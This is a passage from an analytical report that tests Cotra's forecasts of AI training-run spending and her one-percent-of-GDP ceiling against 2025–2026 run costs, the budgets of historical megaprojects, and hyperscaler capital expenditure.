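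Generated data cause a similar problem. Denain and Wu count the computation a model uses to write practice problems before the final run as research, but they count the computation it uses to attempt problems during reinforcement learning as part of the final run. Moving work from one stage to the other could therefore change the reported cost of the run without changing the developer's overall budget.

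None of this mattered much for GPT-3, because almost all of its training was pre-training. For later models, two careful estimates of "the cost of the largest run" can differ by a factor of two or more, even if both use the same hourly price.

### The forecast for 2025

American consumer prices rose by about a quarter from 2020 to 2025, so Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run in 2020 dollars equals about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars. The table converts the estimates for the largest known run into 2020 dollars. The outlay estimate assumes a 100-day run, which would take about 100,000 chips, and a cost of $31,000 to $50,000 per chip, including its share of servers and network.

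| Measure | Largest known run of 2025, in 2020 dollars | Did it reach $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | about $350 million | No, about a third |
| Cloud rental cost | $300–600 million | No, a third to a little over half |
| Capital outlay | $2.5–4 billion | Yes, several times over |

Rental cost is the measure that matches Cotra's forecast, and by that measure her forecast was too high by a factor of about two to three. Her conservative forecast of $300 million was closer. Grok 4's training run, at $490 million, or roughly $390 million in 2020 dollars, reached 8.6 of the ten doublings she expected from a $1 million start. If the cost of the most expensive runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will close the remaining 2.5-fold gap in about a year.

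The forecast could still be correct. It covers unannounced runs, and OpenAI's budget could have paid for a billion-dollar run in 2025. Grok 4's chip-hours are also uncertain, and the run may have cost more than estimated, at $800 million in 2025, or about $640 million in 2020 dollars. But a company that had spent more than twice as much as xAI on one run would have had good reason to release the result, so it is more likely that the forecast was too high by a factor of two.

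The forecast looks much too low when compared with the cost of buying the chips, but only because the two measure different things. Even if xAI had spread Grok 4's training over a full year, it would have needed about 28,000 chips, which would have cost around $1 billion to buy.

Cotra's forecast was more accurate in FLOP than in dollars because her errors on spending and chip prices almost canceled. Her growth rates imply that the largest run of 2025 would use about 4,000 times as much computation as AlphaStar, and Grok 4 used about 3,800 times as much. Between the two runs, spending rose by a factor of roughly 490 before adjusting for inflation, and the computation a dollar buys rose by a factor of nearly eight.

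This result would not have held with her revised 2022 estimate of FLOP per dollar, which is almost four times what xAI got. At that rate, a $1 billion run would have used more than seven times as much compute as Grok 4.

### Whether Cotra's growth rate was close

A comparison of growth rates led to a more favorable judgment of Cotra. In 2025 John Crox checked the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which adds AI's own contribution to AI research to the biological anchors framework. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections of what companies planned to do next. Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra in Astral Codex Ten and judged both Cotra and Davidson "pretty close on willingness to spend".

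Crox's comparison measures how fast companies' spending on chips and data centers grows each year. Cotra's term is the cost of computation for a single run, which can grow at a different rate. If a company buys no new chips but trains on them for twice as long, its hardware spending stays the same and the cost of the run doubles. The comparison treats the length of training runs as a separate factor, whereas a rental cost like Cotra's already includes it.

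Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training runs. Cottier and colleagues use a 1.2-fold annual increase in training time. Dividing the 2.4-fold annual growth in the cost of a run by that figure would leave twofold growth in hardware spending. Their direct estimate for hardware is higher, at 2.5-fold, because it covers a somewhat different set of models.

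Cotra projected that spending would grow fourfold a year until 2025 and 1.4-fold a year afterward. The measured growth of 2.4-fold a year lies between these rates and isn't especially close to either. Over five years, growth of 2.4-fold instead of 1.4-fold a year would make spending about 14 times higher. The corresponding error for algorithms is about 65-fold, so spending looks like one of the better forecasts by comparison.

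Alexander reports that effective computation, which combines the size of runs with better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Crox found that replacing the original numbers in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's moves its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Some of the numbers were projections, so this tests Cotra and Davidson partly against later forecasts and not only against what happened.

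The slowdown that Cotra expected after 2025 has not appeared in company budgets. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the cost of the largest run grew only 1.4-fold a year while OpenAI's budget tripled, the run's share of the budget would fall by more than half each year. That could happen for a while if developers put most new chips into experiments and serving customers.

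Limits on run length may slow cost growth sooner. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, the cost of a run can keep growing at its recent pace only if developers add chips faster than they have so far, either by building larger clusters or by spreading one run across several clusters.

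## Where the ceiling of one percent of GDP comes from

Cotra based her spending ceiling on two American megaprojects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she puts the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years (0.34% a year), and Apollo at about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years (0.9% a year). From these figures she assumed that the computation for a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

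One percent of GDP is more than either project cost per year but less than either cost in total, so it matters whether the ceiling is compared with annual or total cost. Later uses of the ceiling don't settle which comparison is right. Epoch AI, for example, took its $233 billion threshold from Cotra rather than deriving it separately.

### Totals and annual rates

The standard comparison of the two projects is Stine's 2009 report for the US Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Stine finds that each project cost 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year.

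The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. American GDP was about $225 billion in 1944, so the whole project cost about 1% of one year's GDP, or 0.2% a year. Stine gives 1946 as the peak year, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, so 1944 is more plausible. GDP was almost the same in both years, so the choice hardly affects the percentage.

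Apollo's cost is harder to establish because it depends on what one includes. Stine uses $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, warns against using the data behind that figure, which show no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although it first flew in 1961. Using NASA's budget submissions, Dreier estimates $20.6 billion in direct costs, or $25.8 billion with facilities, salaries and overhead. Adding the Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes brings the total to $28 billion.

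Apollo received $3.0 billion in 1966, its peak year, when GDP was a little over $800 billion. This gives Stine's figure of 0.4%. The higher figure of 0.8%, from Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), covers all of NASA. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, Apollo and related programs accounted for about 60% of NASA's spending from 1960 to 1973.

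| Share of GDP | Manhattan Project | Apollo program |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's total | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Cotra's total, per year | 0.34% over 5 years | 0.9% over 4 years |
| Recalculated total | 1.0% | 2.4–3.2% |
| Recalculated total, per year | 0.2% over 5 years | 0.2% over 14 years |
| Peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) |

The recalculated totals use the GDP of 1944 and 1966, and the range for Apollo runs from $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion.

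Cotra's figures are too high, especially her 3.6% of a year's GDP for Apollo. Four years of spending at Apollo's peak rate would cost 1.6%, and four years of NASA's entire budget at its peak would cost only 3.2%. Her figure is closer to the cost of the whole Apollo program over 14 years.

Dividing each project's full cost by GDP at its outset gives both of her percentages. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion was 1.7% of GDP in 1941, and Apollo's $19.4 billion was 3.6% of GDP in 1960. The match may be a coincidence, but this method would explain why both percentages are too high, since GDP grew rapidly during both projects.

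Other writers have mixed up totals and annual rates too. An article on Lawfare says that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed about 0.4% of GDP annually, which was true only at their peaks. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP in 1945, which is roughly its whole cost divided by one year's GDP. It also lists Apollo at 0.7% in 1966, close to the share for all of NASA.

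A long program's total cost can be a much larger share of one year's GDP than its annual cost. According to Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, the F-35 fighter will cost the United States about $16 billion a year over 60 years. The total is 4.6% of American GDP in 2020, a larger share than Apollo's, but the annual cost is less than 0.1%.

Cotra's ceiling applies to the total cost of one training run. On the recalculated totals, 1% of GDP is about the cost of the Manhattan Project and a third to two fifths of the cost of Apollo. That seems modest for a technology that could transform the economy, though the two projects' totals cover a much wider range of expenses than the computation for a final training run.

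### A whole project compared with one run

The megaprojects' totals include construction, salaries, research and failed attempts, all of which Cotra's figure for a training run excludes. She puts the cost of a whole project at two to ten times the cost of the run, so a run at the ceiling implies a project that costs 2% to 10% of a year's GDP.

| Project cost as a multiple of the run | Whole project | Per year over five years | Per year over four years |
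|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% of GDP | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4% of GDP | 0.8% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% of GDP | 2% | 2.5% |

Even at the lowest multiple, the project would cost as much in an average year as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year. At the highest, it would cost ten times the Manhattan Project's annual average and more than twice NASA's peak share. Based on the 2025 GDP assumed in Cotra's model, the whole project would cost between $490 billion and $2.4 trillion in 2020 dollars.

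If the final run takes less than a year and the developer pays for it as it goes, the run alone would cost 1% of GDP in the peak year, whatever the multiple. That is two and a half times the peak share of GDP spent on either megaproject.

If the final run takes 10% to 50% of an AI project's budget, a project limited to the Manhattan Project's cost, 1% of GDP, can spend 0.1% to 0.5% of GDP on the run. A project limited to Apollo's cost, taken as $25.8 billion, can spend 0.3% to 1.6%. With Cotra's own percentages, the ranges are 0.17% to 0.85% for the Manhattan Project and 0.36% to 1.8% for Apollo. The Manhattan Project therefore doesn't support a 1% run on either set of figures, and Apollo supports one only if the rest of the project is fairly cheap.

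The Manhattan Project's accounts offer a rough check on the multiple. The closest equivalent to a final training run was the production of the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down $1.89 billion of spending by site and separates the cost of building each plant from the cost of running it. Running the three uranium enrichment plants and the plutonium works at Hanford cost about $286 million, or 15% of the total. On that basis, the whole project cost 6.6 times as much as producing this material.

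Including the construction of those plants raises their share to 74% and lowers the multiple to 1.4. Since a rental cost like Cotra's covers part of the purchase price, the best equivalent lies between the figures with and without construction. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4% of the total. The equivalent of the final run cost between 0.13% and 0.6% of GDP, again below the one percent ceiling.

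Construction made up 73% of the Manhattan Project's spending, so most of it was capital outlay. An AI project that had to buy its chips would also need a large capital outlay. Buying the chips for a 100-day run at the ceiling would cost about 8% of a year's GDP, based on the ratio of rent to purchase price used earlier.

### What a project cost and what a government would have paid

A successful project costs less than the most its backers would have paid. The Manhattan Project's original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, less than 0.1% of a year's GDP. The final cost was 15 times as high, and the government kept paying. Stine cites accounts that congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a blank check in February 1944, without knowing what the project was.

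The bomb was also a small part of the war budget, at a little under 1% of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the war, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Brookings estimates that tanks cost about three times as much as the bomb. The government could have found twice as much money if the physicists had needed it. The Manhattan Project's cost is therefore better evidence of a minimum that a government will pay in wartime than of a maximum.

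Apollo may have come closer to a political limit. The Planetary Society calls the program's spending unsustainable, and NASA's budget fell sharply after the mid-1960s. But spending on Apollo peaked three years before the first landing, as one would expect when development gives way to operations, so the decline doesn't show that a larger budget was impossible.

Both projects were unusual, however, which makes them less useful precedents for a company. Stine points out that each responded to a foreign threat, had one clear goal and had the government as its customer. She doubts they are good models for energy research, partly because new energy technology has to succeed commercially. A company that trains AI models faces the same requirement, though a government that saw AI as a military race might not.

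Governments have spent far less on large scientific projects when they weren't facing a threat. Levin and Maas estimate that building the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, just under $2 billion a year. The International Space Station cost $11 billion to $15 billion a year over ten years. The Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP would have equaled about $80 billion a year in 2020. A ceiling based on all large scientific projects would be much lower than one based on the two most urgent.

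### Railways, telecoms and war

Some investment booms and government mobilizations took much more than 1% of GDP. The table shows the most relevant ones, with the Manhattan Project for comparison.

| Precedent | Share of GDP | Main source of money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American railroads, around 1870 | 6% in the peak year | Private investors | An entire industry |
| British railways, 1840s | 15–20% in total, or 3–4% a year | Private investors | An entire industry |
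| American telecom boom, around 2000 | 1–1.2% in the peak year | Companies and their investors | An entire industry |
| Second World War, United States, 1944 | 37.8% | Government | All war spending |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% in the peak year | Government | One project |

The figures for American railroads and telecoms come from Tunguz and from Advisor Perspectives' *AI spending boom massive not unprecedented* (2025), which cites the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky. The wartime figure is Tunguz's. All of these figures are rough, and Tunguz's treatment of the Manhattan Project is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the table.

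Railways are a fairer comparison with AI than Apollo in one respect, because private investors paid for them in the hope of profit. Investors in the British railway mania of the 1830s did make money, and their investment was comparable, as a share of GDP, to about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). Odlyzko puts the investment in the manias of the 1840s and 1860s at 15% to 20% of GDP. The 1840s mania lasted about five years, and Odlyzko notes that almost all the money came from individuals. So an economy can put several percent of GDP a year into a new technology without a war or a government program.

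But these investors were paying for many railway lines built by many companies. A company could open one line and earn fares from it before building the next. A training run is a single purchase, and the buyer has to spend the money before knowing how good the model will be.

If AI companies together invested 6% of GDP in a year, as American railroads did at their peak, and five companies split this equally, each would spend 1.2% of GDP. A final run that took between a tenth and a half of a company's spending would then cost 0.12% to 0.6% of GDP. To reach the 1% ceiling, one company would have to make a third of the industry's investment and put half of it into a single run, so a boom on this scale would make such a run possible without making it likely.

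The telecom boom resembles AI more closely in what it built, since companies laid expensive networks before they had enough customers to fill them. It supports the ceiling less, because the entire industry's investment peaked at about 1% of GDP. To reach the ceiling, one company would have had to control nearly all of that money and spend it on a single project. The present AI build-out already ranks among the largest technology investment booms in American history, according to *The AI investment race* (2026), but that also measures investment across many companies.

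War spending shows how much a government can redirect in an emergency, but it isn't a fair precedent for one training run because it paid for soldiers, ships, aircraft, fuel and food as well as weapons research. The same objection applies to the New Deal, which Tunguz puts at 7.7% of GDP in 1936, and to the interstate highways, at 2.0% in 1964, since both consisted of many separate projects. The Manhattan Project is a better guide to how much of a war budget one technical project can get. It received about 1% of federal spending in its peak year.

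These precedents make a ceiling above 1% of GDP conceivable, mainly if a government or a dominant company puts an exceptional share of investment into one model. They don't show that 1% is too low for an ordinary developer.

### National output or world output

In the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, one reader raised a separate objection to Cotra's choice of GDP, arguing that the buyer would quite possibly be a multinational company that depended more on the world economy than on any one country. Tying the ceiling to world product instead would raise it by two or three doublings at most. If spending doubled every two years, that would allow another four to six years of rapid growth.

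World GDP was about four times US GDP in 2020 at market exchange rates, which accounts for two doublings. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries makes the ratio a little over six, or between two and three doublings. The exchange-rate figure is more relevant because chips trade on a world market, and a company can't buy them more cheaply by earning its revenue in a poorer country.

The commenter also expected parts of the world economy to split apart. Alphabet, Google's parent company, might operate everywhere except China, where Baidu would dominate. Even with this split, the commenter thought the ceiling would be about four times as high.

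Cotra replied that she had considered using world product but would then have wanted a smaller percentage. Although companies were becoming more global, she expected worldwide coordination to remain weaker than national coordination. She chose GDP because it offered more reference points, and said she was quite uncertain about the choice.

Her reply is reasonable up to a point. The percentage comes from national projects, so applying it to the world economy assumes that a global company can command the same share of world output as the American government commanded of American output. If the company could command only a quarter of that share, the ceiling in dollars would be the same as one based on American output. But a company can reach customers and capital abroad without the worldwide coordination that a joint government project would need. The ceiling could therefore be somewhat higher,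 though how much higher is a guess.

The commenter's four to six years are the extra time that spending could keep doubling, but the effect on the date of transformative AI is smaller. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 15 months, better chips and algorithms would take two and a half years to match the gain from a fourfold higher ceiling, and three years and nine months to match the gain from an eightfold higher one.

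## AI capital expenditure as a share of GDP

The largest builders of data centers spent more than 1% of American GDP on new facilities and equipment in 2025, and they will spend more than 2% in 2026. These figures are capital expenditure (capex), which is everything the companies spend in a year on long-lived assets. Cotra's ceiling limits only what one project pays for the computation of one training run, so the figures don't show that AI has passed it.

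### What the largest builders spend

Most totals cover four American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Some add Oracle, which rents out computing capacity. Voronoi puts the capex of all five at $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025.

Other totals for 2025 run from $411 billion, in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, to almost $500 billion, in Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale.) Much of the difference probably comes from finance leases, under which a company gets equipment now and pays for it over several years. Some companies include these leases in the capex they announce and others don't, so Epoch AI used regulatory filings to count them for all five. The sources also disagree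 about Microsoft, whose annual capex rose by $80 billion from 2022 to 2025 according to Voronoi but by $58 billion according to Compare the Cloud.

The newest figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the results that the four largest companies announced in October 2026. Microsoft's quarterly figure below is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 | Guidance as a share of US GDP |
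|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
| All four | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

The quarterly total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Amazon alone spent at an annual rate of $315 billion, just under 1% of GDP. But Amazon Web Services, its cloud division, accounted for only 65% of that, and it rents computing capacity to many other companies. The rest went to Amazon's other businesses, including warehouses and a satellite network.

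For 2027 the companies have so far given a direction and not an amount. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Outside forecasts differ widely, partly because they count different companies:

- Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four largest.
- Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports on research by the credit-rating agency S&P, which covers the five plus SpaceX.
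- The market researcher TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine companies, including four Chinese ones, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
- The bank UBS expects $1.75 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天 云厂商明年资本开支达1.75万亿美元* (2026), though its chief economist warns that public opposition to data centers could delay some of it.

The next table combines the figures by year. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives the 2024 figure and the lower figure for 2025. The 2023 figure of about $150 billion is extrapolated back from Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion for 2026, which continues the growth of about 70% a year that Epoch finds since GPT-4 came out. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) gives the higher figure for 2026.

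| Year | Capex | Companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162 billion | Five | 0.6% |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | Five | 0.5% |
| 2024 | $251 billion | Four | 0.9% |
| 2025 | $416 billion to almost $500 billion | Four or five | 1.3–1.6% |
| 2026 | $720 billion to over $800 billion | Four or five | 2.3–2.5% |
| 2027 (forecasts) | $1 trillion to $1.75 trillion | Four to nine | 2.9–5.1% |

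The shares use rounded GDP in current dollars, which rises from $26 trillion in 2022 to $32 trillion in 2026 and $34 trillion in 2027. The 2026 GDP figure is consistent with a February estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who put the five companies' planned capex at $646 billion, or about 2% of GDP, according to Silicon Canals. The companies have since raised their planned spending.

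Van Nieuwerburgh considers the longer-term pipeline of American data center projects. If developers complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and keep building after that, they will invest about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That depends on whether they can find enough electricity and money, and capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta already exceeds their operating cash flow.

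### How much of it pays for AI, and how much leaves the country

Only part of capex goes to AI. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, puts the share of 2024 capex spent on AI servers at 55% for Microsoft, 50% for Meta, 42% for Google and 33% for Amazon. Dean expected all four shares to rise in 2025, to a combined 57%.

Servers also need buildings and power. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If all AI equipment requires facility and power spending in the same proportion, and servers make up 57% of capex, then AI's total share of capex is about 85%.

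Nvidia's sales provide a check on the capex figures. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, the company had revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of which, or $108 billion, came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is half of what the four largest builders spent in a quarter, but Nvidia has many other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they also make 71% of Nvidia's data center purchases, they pay Nvidia about $76 billion a quarter, roughly a third of their capex.

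They also buy or design other AI chips. Dean estimated that Nvidia supplied about 60% of AI computing power in 2023 and 2024. Dividing a third by 60% gives about 55% of capex for AI hardware of all kinds, close to Dean's 57%. The inputs are too rough to expect such close agreement. The 60% is a share of computing power, not spending, and Google's own chips cost less than Nvidia's for the same computing power, so 55% may be somewhat too high.

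A large part of the money also goes to sites abroad. The United States has 55% of the world's hyperscale data center capacity, according to research reported by Channel Dive. That figure includes older data centers, and newer AI facilities may be more concentrated in the United States.

Forecasts by the bank Goldman Sachs suggest a slightly higher American share. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects American spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise from an annual rate of more than $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion at the end of 2027. The midpoint, $1.15 trillion, is about 64% of the $1.8 trillion that Goldman projects worldwide for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). If the American share is 55% to 64%, the four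 largest companies would spend $400 billion to $470 billion in the United States in 2026, or 1.3% to 1.5% of GDP.

### From the industry's capex to one training run

Capex pays for assets that last for years and that mostly serve customers and experiments. Several developers also share them. To compare capex with Cotra's ceiling, one has to work out how much of this hardware a single run uses up. For 2026, a middle estimate goes like this:

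1. The five largest builders spend about $800 billion, or 2.5% of GDP.
2. About 70% of this goes to AI, which leaves $560 billion. This lies between the 57% for servers alone and the 85% that includes construction. Some data centers last 40 years, so a run uses up far less of a building than of the chips inside it.
3. The five companies own 71% of AI computing, so the whole world spends about $790 billion.
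4. The largest single developer uses 14% of the world's AI computing. This is Dean's projection for April 2026 to March 2027. The developer's share of the hardware is worth $110 billion.
5. One run occupies 40% of those chips, worth $44 billion. Dean estimates that OpenAI had the use of 250,000 H100-class chips on average in 2024, and that its largest run could have used 100,000 of them for four months.
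6. The hardware lasts five years and the run takes four months, so the run uses up one fifteenth of its value, or $2.9 billion.

The result is 0.009% of GDP. At rental prices, which are about twice as high and match Cotra's ceiling, the run costs about $6 billion, or 0.02% of GDP.

Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 provides an independent check. In the earlier 200,000-chip example, a year's rent was 44% of the purchase price. At that ratio, $110 billion of hardware would rent for $48 billion a year, close to OpenAI's budget.

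Each of the assumptions could still be wrong. The table combines low values and high values.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five largest builders | $800 billion | $800 billion | $800 billion |
| AI share | 57% | 70% | 85% |
| The five companies' share of world AI computing | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Largest developer's share of world AI computing | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| Share of the developer's chips in one run | 22% | 40% | 40% |
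| Length of the run | 4 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| Lifetime of the hardware | 6 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Cost of the run to an owner | $0.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $19 billion |
| Cost of the run at rental prices | $1.4 billion | $6 billion | $38 billion |
| Rental cost as a share of GDP | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

The developer shares of 9% and 20% are Dean's figures for late 2025 and the end of 2027. The low value for the share of chips used in one run comes from comparing the same 100,000 chips with the 460,000 that OpenAI had by the end of 2024. Nine months is the longest run that Epoch AI considers economical. Alphabet uses a six-year lifetime for its servers, and IEEE ComSoc (2025) gives a typical depreciation rate of 20% a year, which implies a lifetime of five years. A three-year lifetime roughly matches the rate at which Cottier's formula writes off new chips.

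The high case is unlikely because it requires every assumption to favor a higher figure. However, the calculation leaves out chips bought in earlier years that are still running, which lowers its result. If spending has grown 70% a year, including purchases from the three previous years and counting the current year's as available for half the year on average would add about 60%. That would raise the high case to 0.2% of GDP, still a fifth of the ceiling.

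With the middle assumptions, the five companies would have to spend about $43 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces, before one run cost 1% of GDP. Growth in total capex therefore can't bring a run to the ceiling unless a single run also uses a larger share of the hardware. If one developer controlled half of the $790 billion of AI hardware in the example and used that entire half on a single run for nine months, the rent would be about $130 billion, or 0.4% of GDP.

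Dean's scenario assumes that the leading developer's share of the world's computing power rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later. But it also assumes that experiments and generating training data take up more of the developer's chips, so the share devoted to training runs falls from 40% to 20%, offsetting much of the increase.

### The cost of a single site

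The cost of building one site is closer to the ceiling of 1% of GDP than the cost of a training run is, because it includes the full price of assets that will outlast any run. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion. That $41 billion is 0.13% of GDP in 2026, or about an eighth of the ceiling, while the middle estimate for a run is about a fiftieth of the ceiling.

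Several companies are building campuses of about a gigawatt or more. At $41 billion per gigawatt, a two-gigawatt site costs 0.26% of GDP and a five-gigawatt site 0.64%. A site would need almost eight gigawatts to cost 1%, and its owner would normally spread the construction over several years. The company that uses a site also may not pay for it up front. Fitzgerald expects data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that Meta will lease to cost $41 billion in total, and Meta is investing only 20% of that.

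A training run that used an entire one-gigawatt campus would cost far less than building the campus. About two thirds of the $41 billion construction cost, or $28 billion, pays for computing equipment. At the ratio used earlier, renting that equipment for 100 days costs 12% of its price, or $3.4 billion. Building the campus therefore costs 0.13% of GDP, while the training run costs 0.01%.

By 2030, the outlay could exceed 1% of GDP while the cost of the run stays below 1%. The next table applies the same rental rate to Epoch AI's three scenarios for the largest cluster. It assumes GDP grows 5% a year in current dollars, to about $39 trillion in 2030.

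| Scenario for 2030 | Cost of the cluster | Share of GDP | Rent for 100 days, share of GDP | Rent for nine months, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Median | $200 billion | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction in 2025 but stop building larger ones, for instance because AI progress disappoints. The aggressive scenario requires much faster construction and investors who expect AI to earn trillions of dollars within a decade. Epoch AI first considered higher spending for the median and aggressive scenarios but lowered it because all the projected runs together would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

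Even a nine-month training run on a trillion-dollar cluster would cost slightly less than Cotra's spending ceiling, although the cluster's backers would have to risk 2.6% of GDP up front.

### AI investment in the national accounts

AI capex equal to 2.3% of GDP can contribute less than 2.3% of the country's output, because some of the spending may go to imports. GDP measures production inside the country, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, and then subtract imports. If an American company buys a $50,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $50,000, and GDP stays the same.

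This correction matters for claims about economic growth but not for the spending ceiling. The buyer of an imported chip still has to pay $50,000, and Cotra uses GDP only to estimate how much a buyer could afford.

Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, uses official investment statistics to estimate the size of the boom. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings equaled 2.5% of GDP, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The difference of 1.2% of GDP, a little under $400 billion a year, is a rough estimate of what AI has added. Klein finds no similar jump in software investment.

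Goldman's figure of more than $900 billion by the end of 2026 is over twice as high. It includes intellectual property as well as hardware, and Goldman says the official statistics undercount investment in semiconductors. Klein's increase over the average also leaves out any AI equipment that companies bought in place of ordinary servers. The two figures are therefore better treated as a range of about 1.2% to 2.8% of GDP.

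Estimates of the effect on growth are much smaller. According to Reuters, Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2027 if semiconductors are counted, and 0.2 points if they aren't. American AI spending would grow by about $500 billion that year, or 1.5% of GDP, so even the larger estimate is less than half of the gross increase. *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that Goldman puts the boost so far at only about 0.1 points, mainly because much of the money goes to foreign makers of chips and servers.

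The same gap between gross and net appeared in the third quarter of 2026. Economist James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) describes a contribution from AI investment that was big before subtracting imports and more modest afterward. Hamilton attributes the improvement over the previous quarter mainly to inventories, goods that companies have produced but not yet sold. The government first estimated growth at an annual rate of 3.4%, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3%.

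Growth figures can also lead readers to underestimate the level of spending. 方 reports a Goldman forecast that hyperscaler capex will peak at about 1.5% of GDP in the fourth quarter of 2026, but 东方财富网's *高盛：AI算力资本开支增速即将见顶 乐观情景大盘可涨30%* (2026) describes the 1.5% as the change from a year earlier. It can't be the level, because the four largest companies were already spending at an annual rate of 2.6% of GDP in the third quarter. A year-on-year change fits their results much better, since their third-quarter capex was up about 1.2% of GDP from a year earlier.

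The distinction explains how Goldman can expect the boost to growth to fade in 2027 while also expecting spending to keep rising. Investment adds to GDP growth only when it increases. If AI spending reached $1.4 trillion a year and stayed there, it would still equal nearly 4% of GDP, but its direct contribution to growth would be zero.

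## When spending growth would reach the ceiling

The industry's capital expenditure passed 1% of American GDP in 2025, but a single training run in 2026 probably costs only about 0.02%. How long a run would take to reach Cotra's ceiling depends on its present cost and its growth rate:

years to the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ present cost) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Spending would have to grow about 620-fold from Grok 4's $490 million training run to equal 1% of GDP in 2025. If the ceiling rises by 3% a year with GDP, dividing the annual growth factor in spending by 1.03 gives the growth relative to the ceiling. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year would then reach the ceiling in about five years. With Cotra's two-year doubling time, it would take about 20 years.

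### Forecasts based on OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or growing roughly elevenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) worked out how long anyone could afford this growth. If chip prices fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, as Carey assumed, the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

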